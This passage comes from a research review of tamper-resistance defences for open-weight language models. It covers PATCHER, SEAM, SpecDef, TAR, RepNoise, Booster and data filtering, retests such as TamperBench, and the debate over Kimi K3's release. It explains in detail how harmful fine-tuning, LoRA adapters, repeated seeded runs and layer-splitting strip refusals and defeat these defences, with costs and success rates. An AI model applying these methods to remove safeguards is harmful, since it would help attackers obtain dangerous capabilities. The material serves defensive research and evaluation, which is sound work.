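Two theoretical results support this design. The first gives an upper limit on the error in the training gradient, and the limit shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. The second shows that reusing δ adds only a small term to this limit if the steps are small and δ isn't reused for too long. Both assume that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

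In the main test, the attacker fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. With ordinary supervised safety training, the attack success rate afterwards was 56.0% on AdvBench, 38.8% on BeaverTails and 58.6% on HEx-PHI, three sets of harmful requests. With PATCHER, it was 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%. PATCHER gave no robust protection with 50 simulated attack steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. PATCHER also helped against jailbreaks that don't change the weights, reducing one automated method's success rate from 53.5% to 15.0%.

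PATCHER requires modestly more computing time and memory from the developer than ordinary safety training. It took 2.25 hours instead of one and used 44 GB of memory instead of 35 GB. A version that runs attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 hours but needed 91 GB across several GPUs.

The size of the gain depends heavily on which model judges the answers. With Qwen3-Max, the main judge, attack success across the three test sets averaged about 51% for ordinary safety training and 21% for PATCHER, a relative reduction of 59%. With four other judge models, the reduction in the same experiment was between 22% and 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averages, for example, were 21.6% and 16.9%. The paper takes PATCHER's lower rate with every judge as support for its conclusion, but a reduction of about a quarter is much less impressive than one of more than half.

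The protection also weakened when the attack differed from the simulated ones, which all used full fine-tuning at a single learning rate. The table shows average attack success on the same small model, as scored by the main judge.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, same learning rate as simulated | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, five times the rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
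| Rank-32 LoRA, same rate as simulated | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Rank-32 LoRA, five times the rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Rank-128 LoRA, five times the rate | 73.9% | 63.3% |

At the learning rate used in the simulated attacks, rank-32 LoRA barely weakened the safeguards of even the model with ordinary safety training. This is weak evidence of resistance, because LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. At the higher rate, PATCHER's advantage over ordinary training was between 6 and 11 points. An adapter trained at a suitable rate still removes most of the refusals, and the paper suggests simulating attacks at higher learning rates.

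### Making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that lets harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model's general ability.

It does this by setting two gradients against each other. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_ord the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η × g_harm, which changes the ordinary loss by about

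−η × g_harm · g_ord = −η × ‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_ord‖ × cos(angle between them)

A step of harmful training improves ordinary answers if the cosine between the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses is positive, and worsens them if it is negative. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05.

SEAM therefore includes the cosine in its training loss, which has three parts:

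loss = unlearning term + α × loss on refusals + β × cos(g_harm, g_ord)

The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to lower it and damages the model more in the process. The refusal term keeps the model stable and safe in the meantime. Computing the exact gradient of the cosine term would require second derivatives for billions of parameters, so SEAM estimates it by comparing gradients at nearby points. Removing the cosine term eliminated the self-destructive effect, and removing the refusal term reduced the model's performance to roughly chance.

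On Llama 2 7B, SEAM took 500 training steps with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. Average accuracy on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, 16% instead of 24%. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to train a model on seven categories of harm, then attacked it with examples from the other seven. Each table cell gives harmfulness, as rated by a classifier, followed by general ability, both in percent.

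| Attacker's learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| 1 | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The strong attacks left the model barely able to do anything, but the weakest attack in this table narrowly succeeded under Wang and colleagues' rule, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. Even so, the same attack made the undefended model more than twice as harmful. An attacker who ruins the model loses only one training run, since they still have the original download and can try again with gentler settings.

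An attacker might mix ordinary examples into the harmful data to preserve the model's general ability, but if the gradients from the two kinds of data are equal and opposite, they cancel, and training on both makes no progress. The results fit this explanation. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6%, while the SEAM model's rose to only 9.5% and its general ability didn't change. But SEAM measures the gradients only on its own training examples and near the released weights, so they may stop opposing each other as an attacker's training moves the weights further away. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks aimed at SEAM and left to future work more specialized ones that would pursue one harmful task while preserving general ability.

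They also compared gradients across differently trained models. In an ordinary model, the gradients from harmful and harmless data were hard to tell apart, which may be one reason harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Booster separated them somewhat, and SEAM pointed them in opposite directions.

### Slowing training in one dimension

Booster and TAR both try to make each step of harmful training less effective. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examine how much protection any defence can provide by slowing training. A model with one parameter illustrates the difficulty with this approach.

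Let x be the distance between the parameter's current value and the value the attacker wants, and let the attacker's loss be (c/2)x². The constant c is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is cx, so one step at learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

If ηc = 0.1, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance. After n steps the fraction left is 0.9ⁿ, and the attacker has covered 90% of the distance when

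n = log 0.1 / log 0.9 ≈ 22

Now suppose the developer makes the loss flatter and cuts c to a tenth of its value. Each step then removes only 1%, and the same progress takes log 0.1 / log 0.99 ≈ 229 steps. The attacker can cancel this by multiplying the learning rate by ten, which requires no extra compute. Then ηc is 0.1 again and the attack takes 22 steps, as before. Rosati and colleagues consider simple flattening unlikely to work for this reason, though they leave open whether a more selective kind might offer some resistance. The same objection applies to Booster to the extent that Booster works by making harmful gradients smaller.

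Raising the curvature is more promising, because it limits the learning rate. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots the target by more than the distance it started from, and training diverges. With a single parameter, the attacker can prevent this by lowering the learning rate. But a real model has billions of parameters, and its optimizer usually applies one base learning rate to all of them. Suppose x still has c = 1, and the developer adds a second direction with a curvature of 1,000. The learning rate must then stay below 2/1,000 = 0.002. At 0.001, each step reduces x by 0.1%, so covering 90% of the distance takes about 2,300 steps instead of 22.

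According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models also fail to learn at all when the learning rate is below about 10⁻⁶. If the loss curvature is high enough, every learning rate is either too large for stable training or too small to have any effect.

They considered two other ways of slowing an attacker and rejected both. A developer could try to trap training in a bad region of the loss, but such regions are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. Or it could start the model further from the attacker's goal. Fine-tuning begins close to its goal because pre-training has already done most of the work, and attempts to push the weights further away afterwards have failed. (Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training is a separate approach.)

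### Raising curvature without changing the model

Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. If a layer multiplies its input x by a number w, SpecDef replaces it with two layers, one that multiplies by 1,000w and one that multiplies by 1/1,000. The output is still wx, but a small change to the second number now shifts it 1,000w times as much as the same change to w did before. In a real model, SpecDef enlarges the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output.

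This took under 15 seconds on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On Llama 3.1 8B, general test scores changed by no more than about a point. With a multiplier of one million, harmful fine-tuning of the Llama model diverged at every learning rate tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, a multiplier of 10,000 was enough to make all the LoRA runs diverge. Curvature-aware optimizers didn't get around the defence either.

SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which removes much of the reason to release a model's weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that later versions can restrict the effect to harmful data. They also note that an attacker who notices the extra layers could merge them back together.

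### Why the attacker's cost grows slowly

Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer wouldn't solve the problem by hiding the change better. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. If the largest singular value in any matrix is M, an attacker can spread it over k layers, each of which needs a singular value of only M^(1/k). This adds at most (k − 1) × n layers to a network with n layers.

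If the developer increases M to one million, two layers reduce it to 1,000 per layer, three reduce it to 100 and six reduce it to 10. For a fixed factor per layer, the multiplier that k layers can offset grows exponentially with k, while the size of the attacker's model grows only in proportion to k. If the developer increases M another thousandfold, to one billion, the attacker only has to increase k from six to nine to keep the factor at 10 per layer.

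The experiments support this. When one layer of Llama 3.1 8B was altered, adding a single layer restored normal training against a multiplier of 100,000, and adding three restored it against a multiplier of one billion. The attack required more resources when every layer was altered. For SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, overcoming a multiplier of ten million took about ten times as many parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB, and the time for each training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

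These increases are small next to the gap between the cost of removing safeguards and the cost of pre-training. Even at ten times what Volkov paid, removing the safeguards from Llama 3 70B would cost under $25. But the attack takes more skill, which might matter more than the money. Rosati and colleagues think that even needing a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or few resources, not a state.

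They extend the conclusion to any method that works by making harmful training take longer. That seems a fair objection to resistance measured in training steps, which is how Tamirisa and colleagues mostly tested TAR. It applies less clearly to SEAM, which is meant to spoil the result of the training rather than delay it. The proof covers defences that raise curvature through the weights, and neither TAR nor SEAM is designed to do that. It rules out one way of guaranteeing security but doesn't show that every other way must fail.

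For stronger guarantees, Rosati and colleagues suggest conventional security measures, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, or encryption that allows only permitted computations. Either would restrict what people can do with a downloaded model, so the developer would give up some of the openness that the other methods are meant to preserve.

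## Whether tamper resistance survives independent tests

TAR, Booster and SEAM were all tested by their own developers, who chose the attacks. Real attackers can study the released model before choosing theirs. Since late 2024, outside researchers have retested several hardened models and found little protection against someone who sets out to remove the safeguards.

### Retesting RepNoise and TAR

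In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two tamper-resistance methods, TAR and RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues had called TAR the first method to hold up under the rigorous attacks they considered. RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions look like random noise. They reported that a Llama 2-Chat 7B protected this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team, from Princeton and Google, tested the models that the developers had released and mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their methods could withstand.

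RepNoise's test code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks on their biosecurity model failed completely and the third partly succeeded, raising accuracy on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the undefended model's 70%. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate, but an attacker who kept trying would do better.

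Repetition alone helps an attacker a great deal. If an attack works in one run out of five, the chance that it works at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. On a small model each run may take only minutes.

Attacks also became stronger and more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library. RepNoise's code had computed the loss on the questions and the padding that fills out short examples, as well as the answers, so each attack partly trained the model on irrelevant text. Three quarters of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence.

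In the runs where TAR did resist, the cause seems to have been unstable training early in fine-tuning. The first few steps produced enormous gradients and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. A slightly different learning-rate schedule avoided most of the jump, and the attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

LoRA also largely broke TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had found themselves. But LoRA made up only two of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues count in the original biosecurity tests. Twenty of the 28 were fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The main result was an average over all of them, which gives the successful attacks very little weight. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two restore it to 65%. The average is

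(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 30.6%

but anyone who uses one of the two successful attacks gets 65%.

### Knowledge that was still in the model

RepNoise and the biosecurity version of TAR both aim to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the protected models on data that didn't contain the information. Such data can't restore what was removed, so if a model regains the ability, the information was still there. TAR's model regained much of its accuracy on dangerous biology after fine-tuning on text that TAR's training had treated as harmless. RepNoise's model went back to answering many harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

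Some of the knowledge in an early version of the TAR model could be drawn out without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, when the test program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, more than 45% of the answers were correct. A later version did not have this problem, but it was overly sensitive to ordinary biology questions and complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

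These results cover only two methods, and some attacks on TAR remained unreliable. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap across the field. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best methods have withstood only around several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

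The comparison mixes two units. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only

10,000 / 32 ≈ 313 steps

Some of the gap may therefore come from how people count. This can't explain TAR's case, because its developers claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke it in 1,000.

Neither unit is a good measure of how hard an attack is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of 10,000 steps at about $200, or two cents per step, for the fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance*, a study that filtered dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Breaking a defence that lasted 10,000 steps on such a model would therefore cost no more than the ceiling on Palisade's first projects in 2023.

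### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put many models through the same demanding test. The 21 models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to 8 billion parameters. Five are hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, released by the developers of five different defences. Each model faced nine kinds of tampering:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless data, to represent careless users
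- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data
- harmful fine-tuning in other languages
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the prompt tricks that jailbreaks use
- a change to the model's activations while it runs, which leaves the weights alone

A search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of 21 models and nine attacks, for a total of 7,560 trials. For each pairing, Hossain and colleagues discarded trials in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to stay at or above 40.5%. They then chose the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without the limit, the search would favor models that comply with everything but have lost much of their ability. Qwen3 8B dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when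 trials were selected only for harmfulness.

It is reasonable to expect an attacker to run forty trials. At the $0.50 or less that Volkov paid to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, they would cost at most $20.

Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under its worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. Full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.82 and 0.81. Some of the smallest models looked a little more resistant, mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

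Larger models were no safer in a separate search with 30 trials per model. Under harmful LoRA training, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 compared with 0.83 for its 8B version.

Only two of the five hardened models showed any benefit, and the table compares them with the original model. CRL trains a model to separate its activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. The last column gives the average score over the harmful attacks from another grader, a small model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT scores.

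| Llama 3 8B | MMLU-Pro before attack | Worst-case StrongREJECT | Average, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, and its average benefit was much larger as measured by the second grader. After harmful attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, not far above the 0.10 expected from guessing. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, and more lenient grading raised its score only to 0.24.

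TAR's low starting MMLU-Pro score also makes its result after the attacks harder to interpret. The 10% limit applies to each model's starting score, so an attack on the TAR model counted as long as MMLU-Pro stayed above 0.162. A model this weak could get a high StrongREJECT score with answers that are specific and convincing but wrong, so 0.76 may overstate how much it would help an attacker.

Because a released model might be a poor example of the method behind it, Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on each of three 8-billion-parameter models, using the original papers' recommended settings. Booster, CRL and two others stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores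 to between 0.07 and 0.09 without preventing the attacks. Some of this damage may come from unsuitable settings. Ordinary fine-tuning on a data mix similar to CTRL's did just as much damage.

### A score for the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, also found that TAR protects a model largely by disabling it. They attacked 11 models with full fine-tuning for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps, on the grounds that a model that holds out for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50. At each test they computed

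score = (1 − accuracy on dangerous biology) × (average accuracy on general tests)

and combined the scores into one figure for the whole run. Multiplying the two parts penalizes a defence that buys safety with general ability.

TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, compared with 0.316 for undefended Llama 3.1 8B. The two other hardened versions of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and 0.297. The higher-scoring version's lead of 0.005 over the undefended model means little, since each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was a slightly newer release.

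TAR's scores suggest that its model often failed to answer at all. Over the run it averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for ability, whereas guessing on four-choice questions would earn about 0.75 and 0.25. The model was therefore wrong more often than chance on both kinds of question. A high safety score obtained this way doesn't show that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

The combined score is less useful for ranking the other models. If a model has the same accuracy, a, on dangerous and ordinary questions, its score is a × (1 − a), which peaks at a = 0.5. Above that point, a more accurate model scores lower even if it resists tampering equally well. This may help explain why undefended Qwen3 1.7B came second, at 0.334, ahead of the larger Qwen3 4B, at 0.284.

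### Where the weaker test applies

The best independent evidence for these defences also comes from TamperBench. Several of the methods were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker version of harmful LoRA training, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of Booster and a second implementation of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model.

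Tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Tuned TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama chat model. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, all three defended models still scored at least 0.82.

Tuning also made the defences less damaging in five of six cases. Even so, tuned Booster lowered the Llama chat model's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, about 18% of the original 0.45, which is a bigger loss than TamperBench allows an attacker to cause.

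The weak attack resembles a company fine-tuning a model on its customers' conversations without noticing that a few are harmful. It also resembles an attack on a hosted fine-tuning service, where a customer may have to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones and the provider can limit the length of training. At 16 examples per step, 64 steps would use 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. A provider could combine a model hardened with Booster with data screening and a constrained adapter.

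Anyone who has downloaded the weights can train for more than 64 steps on undiluted data, so the full-strength results apply to them.

The evidence is mixed on whether tamper resistance prevents accidental damage. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on harmless data, CRL lowered its average StrongREJECT score from 0.35 to 0.26. RepNoise did badly in tests with 100 harmless examples, but one of the two sets came from research into which ordinary data weakens safety most, so a typical user would probably do less damage. Qi and colleagues regard protection against careless users as real progress, provided developers don't present it as protection against attackers.

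### Defences proposed since mid-2026

The newest defences don't yet appear to have been tested independently. The published results for PATCHER, the June 2026 method that reuses long simulated attacks, come from its developers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also retests several older defences as rivals, including Booster and TAR. After full fine-tuning on partly harmful data, attack success averaged 51% with ordinary safety training, 55% with Booster and 88% with TAR. The developers of a competing method have little incentive to get the best results from its rivals, and TAR did much worse here than in TamperBench. The finding that Booster didn't help agrees with the independent results.

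Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, instead assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. The method trains the model under a simulated attack, using rank-32 adapters that are merged into the weights before release. The released model should behave normally, but once someone removes its refusals, it should answer dangerous questions fluently but get a critical detail wrong. Russinovich first tested the idea on Qwen3 14B with a harmless marker phrase in place of wrong answers. The marker appeared in 0.55% of the released model's responses and in 99.98% after the attack.

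In the full experiments, seven of eight models met the success criteria. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers to new dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong would find such a model hard to trust. But combining 64 answers to the same question recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts on Qwen3 14B, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models.

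The protection works only if the original model isn't public, because an attacker could otherwise use that copy instead. It doesn't cover attackers who already have correct information and fine-tune on it, and it is mainly meant to stop direct editing of the weights. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of cheap adapters in general. Russinovich took some precautions that earlier developers had skipped, such as designing each attack afresh from the finished model and including a model released after the method and test set were fixed, but other researchers would still need to try their own attacks.

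### What a fair test requires

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers of hardened models state clearly which changes to the weights a defence should survive, then test it thoroughly within those limits. Safes are rated in the same way. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer who claims resistance to fine-tuning in general has to test both LoRA and full fine-tuning across a wide range of data, learning rates and training lengths, while one who claims only to protect careless users can run far fewer tests.

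Within the stated limits, the tester should try as hard as an attacker would. That means using well-tested training code, repeating each attack with different random seeds, tuning it against the hardened model and reporting the worst result for the defence. TamperBench automates much of this, but an automatic search can't replace someone who studies how a particular defence works, as Qi and colleagues did when they found that TAR's resistance came from the first few training steps.

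Tests limited to fine-tuning can also miss easier attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that some hardened models fail against methods that need no training. For this reason, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

The defence's side effects also need testing. A model can score well on one ability test after it has stopped following instructions, or pass one safety test and still reveal dangerous knowledge when the prompt changes. TamperBench's software can measure several kinds of ability, but the published comparison measures ability with 560 MMLU-Pro questions and tests refusals, not attempts to remove knowledge.

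Finally, results would mean more in money than in training steps. The cost of a single run is

cost = cost per step × number of steps

and the first factor rises with the size of the model. The second is unknown for large models. TamperBench's hardened models all have about 8 billion parameters, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports no rigorous study of how any safeguard's resistance changes with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, each step would cost far more than two cents, but nobody has shown whether an attacker would need more steps or fewer.

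## What cheap removal means for releasing weights and selling fine-tuning

No hardening method has yet stopped a determined person from removing a model's refusals, so a developer who publishes weights should expect that some copies will soon refuse nothing. People who accept this disagree about what to do. Some would withhold the weights of the most capable models, others would judge each release by how much risk it adds to what is already available, and a third group would keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The dispute became more urgent in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks.

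### What Kimi K3 could do

Before Kimi K3's weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading closed models from the United States.

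| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The exploit test uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The simulated company network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. It has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one complete attack that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in.

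K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker wouldn't have needed an adapter. The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so an ordinary customer may get less help from them than the table suggests. Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*.

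### Withholding the most capable weights

The main argument for withholding weights is that publication can't be undone. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

This argument applies mainly to models with dangerous abilities, and it depends on other developers showing similar restraint. If a rival publishes an equally capable model five months later, withholding the weights has delayed public access to those abilities by five months. The UK institute estimated in July that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, which gives some idea of the likely delay. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the estimate is based partly on 70 tests of narrow skills, where GLM-5.2 came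 closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks.

A delay of a few months can still give software companies time to find and patch flaws with the closed models before anyone can run an equally capable model without restrictions. It would probably help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and laboratory controls take longer to put in place than software patches.

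Some opposition to open weights has little to do with safeguards. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned after K3's launch that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This appears to be an objection about economics and power, and it has no bearing on whether a particular release would help an attacker. Ball also works for a company that sells access to closed models.

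### Judging a release by the risk it adds

People who favour publishing more weights usually start with the benefits. The UK institute acknowledges several, including a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue, open collaboration, and safety research that requires access to weights. Research on safety-preserving adapters and hardened models needed that access. Open weights also let a hospital or law firm train a model on confidential records without sharing them, and LoRA makes this affordable on a single GPU.

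Moonshot also had a practical reason to release the weights. Scientific American reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines.

On this view, the benefits justify a release unless it adds substantial risk:

added risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it doesn't

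The second term is hard to estimate, and the answer can depend on which models are used for comparison. In the simulated network, K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, a clear advance for open models, but it fell 11.5 steps short of the best closed models and so added nothing new by that comparison. Comparing it with closed models would be fair only if an attacker could get as much help from them, but their providers can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban users. A comparison with existing open models is more realistic, but OpenAI's researchers, who used it for GPT-OSS, conceded that a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous one.

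Cheap adapters let more people benefit from local adaptation. They also let people remove a model's refusals, so the first term in this calculation should describe the model without them. A developer who tests only the released model will underestimate the risk, unless the model, like K3, barely refuses to begin with.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals can't reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter has two stages:

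1. A program searches every document for technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. In the main phase of training, this cleared 91.58% of documents.
2. A small text classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove.

The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skips it and removes everything flagged in the first stage. In the final phase of training, the stricter version removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage version removed 4.96%. Nearly half of what the stricter version threw away was therefore text that the classifier would have kept. (Both models used the stricter filter in the main phase.)

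O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and built a second test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

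The attack on these models was much longer than most tests of hardened weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 24,453 papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, with two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Averaged over the four runs, the filtered models resisted substantially throughout and withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best earlier methods.

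Circuit breaking, one of the methods they compared, itself trains LoRA adapters to push the model's activations on dangerous text away from their usual directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid this protection but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is probably because circuit breaking, like the earlier methods that Qi and colleagues broke using harmless data, only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights.

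Filtering is therefore the most durable protection tested so far, but 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The biology dataset and its companions cost their makers over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands. That is far more than it costs to remove refusals, though here too only one person has to spend the money.

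A model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such text could simply read it. That is a fair reply for small models that mostly repeat facts, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can explain a paper and plan the work it describes.

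The method also does little to make a model refuse harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can learn from almost any text. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training. No one has shown that the result holds for much larger models, which might infer the missing facts from the general biology left in their training data. The models in this study had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size.

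O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology by mixing altered papers into the last phase of training. This didn't help, and it often increased the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect the papers made the models more familiar with the subject without giving them a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of K3 with much more post-training. The company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding work, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It said it didn't want its open weights to extend the limit of what any model can do in hacking.

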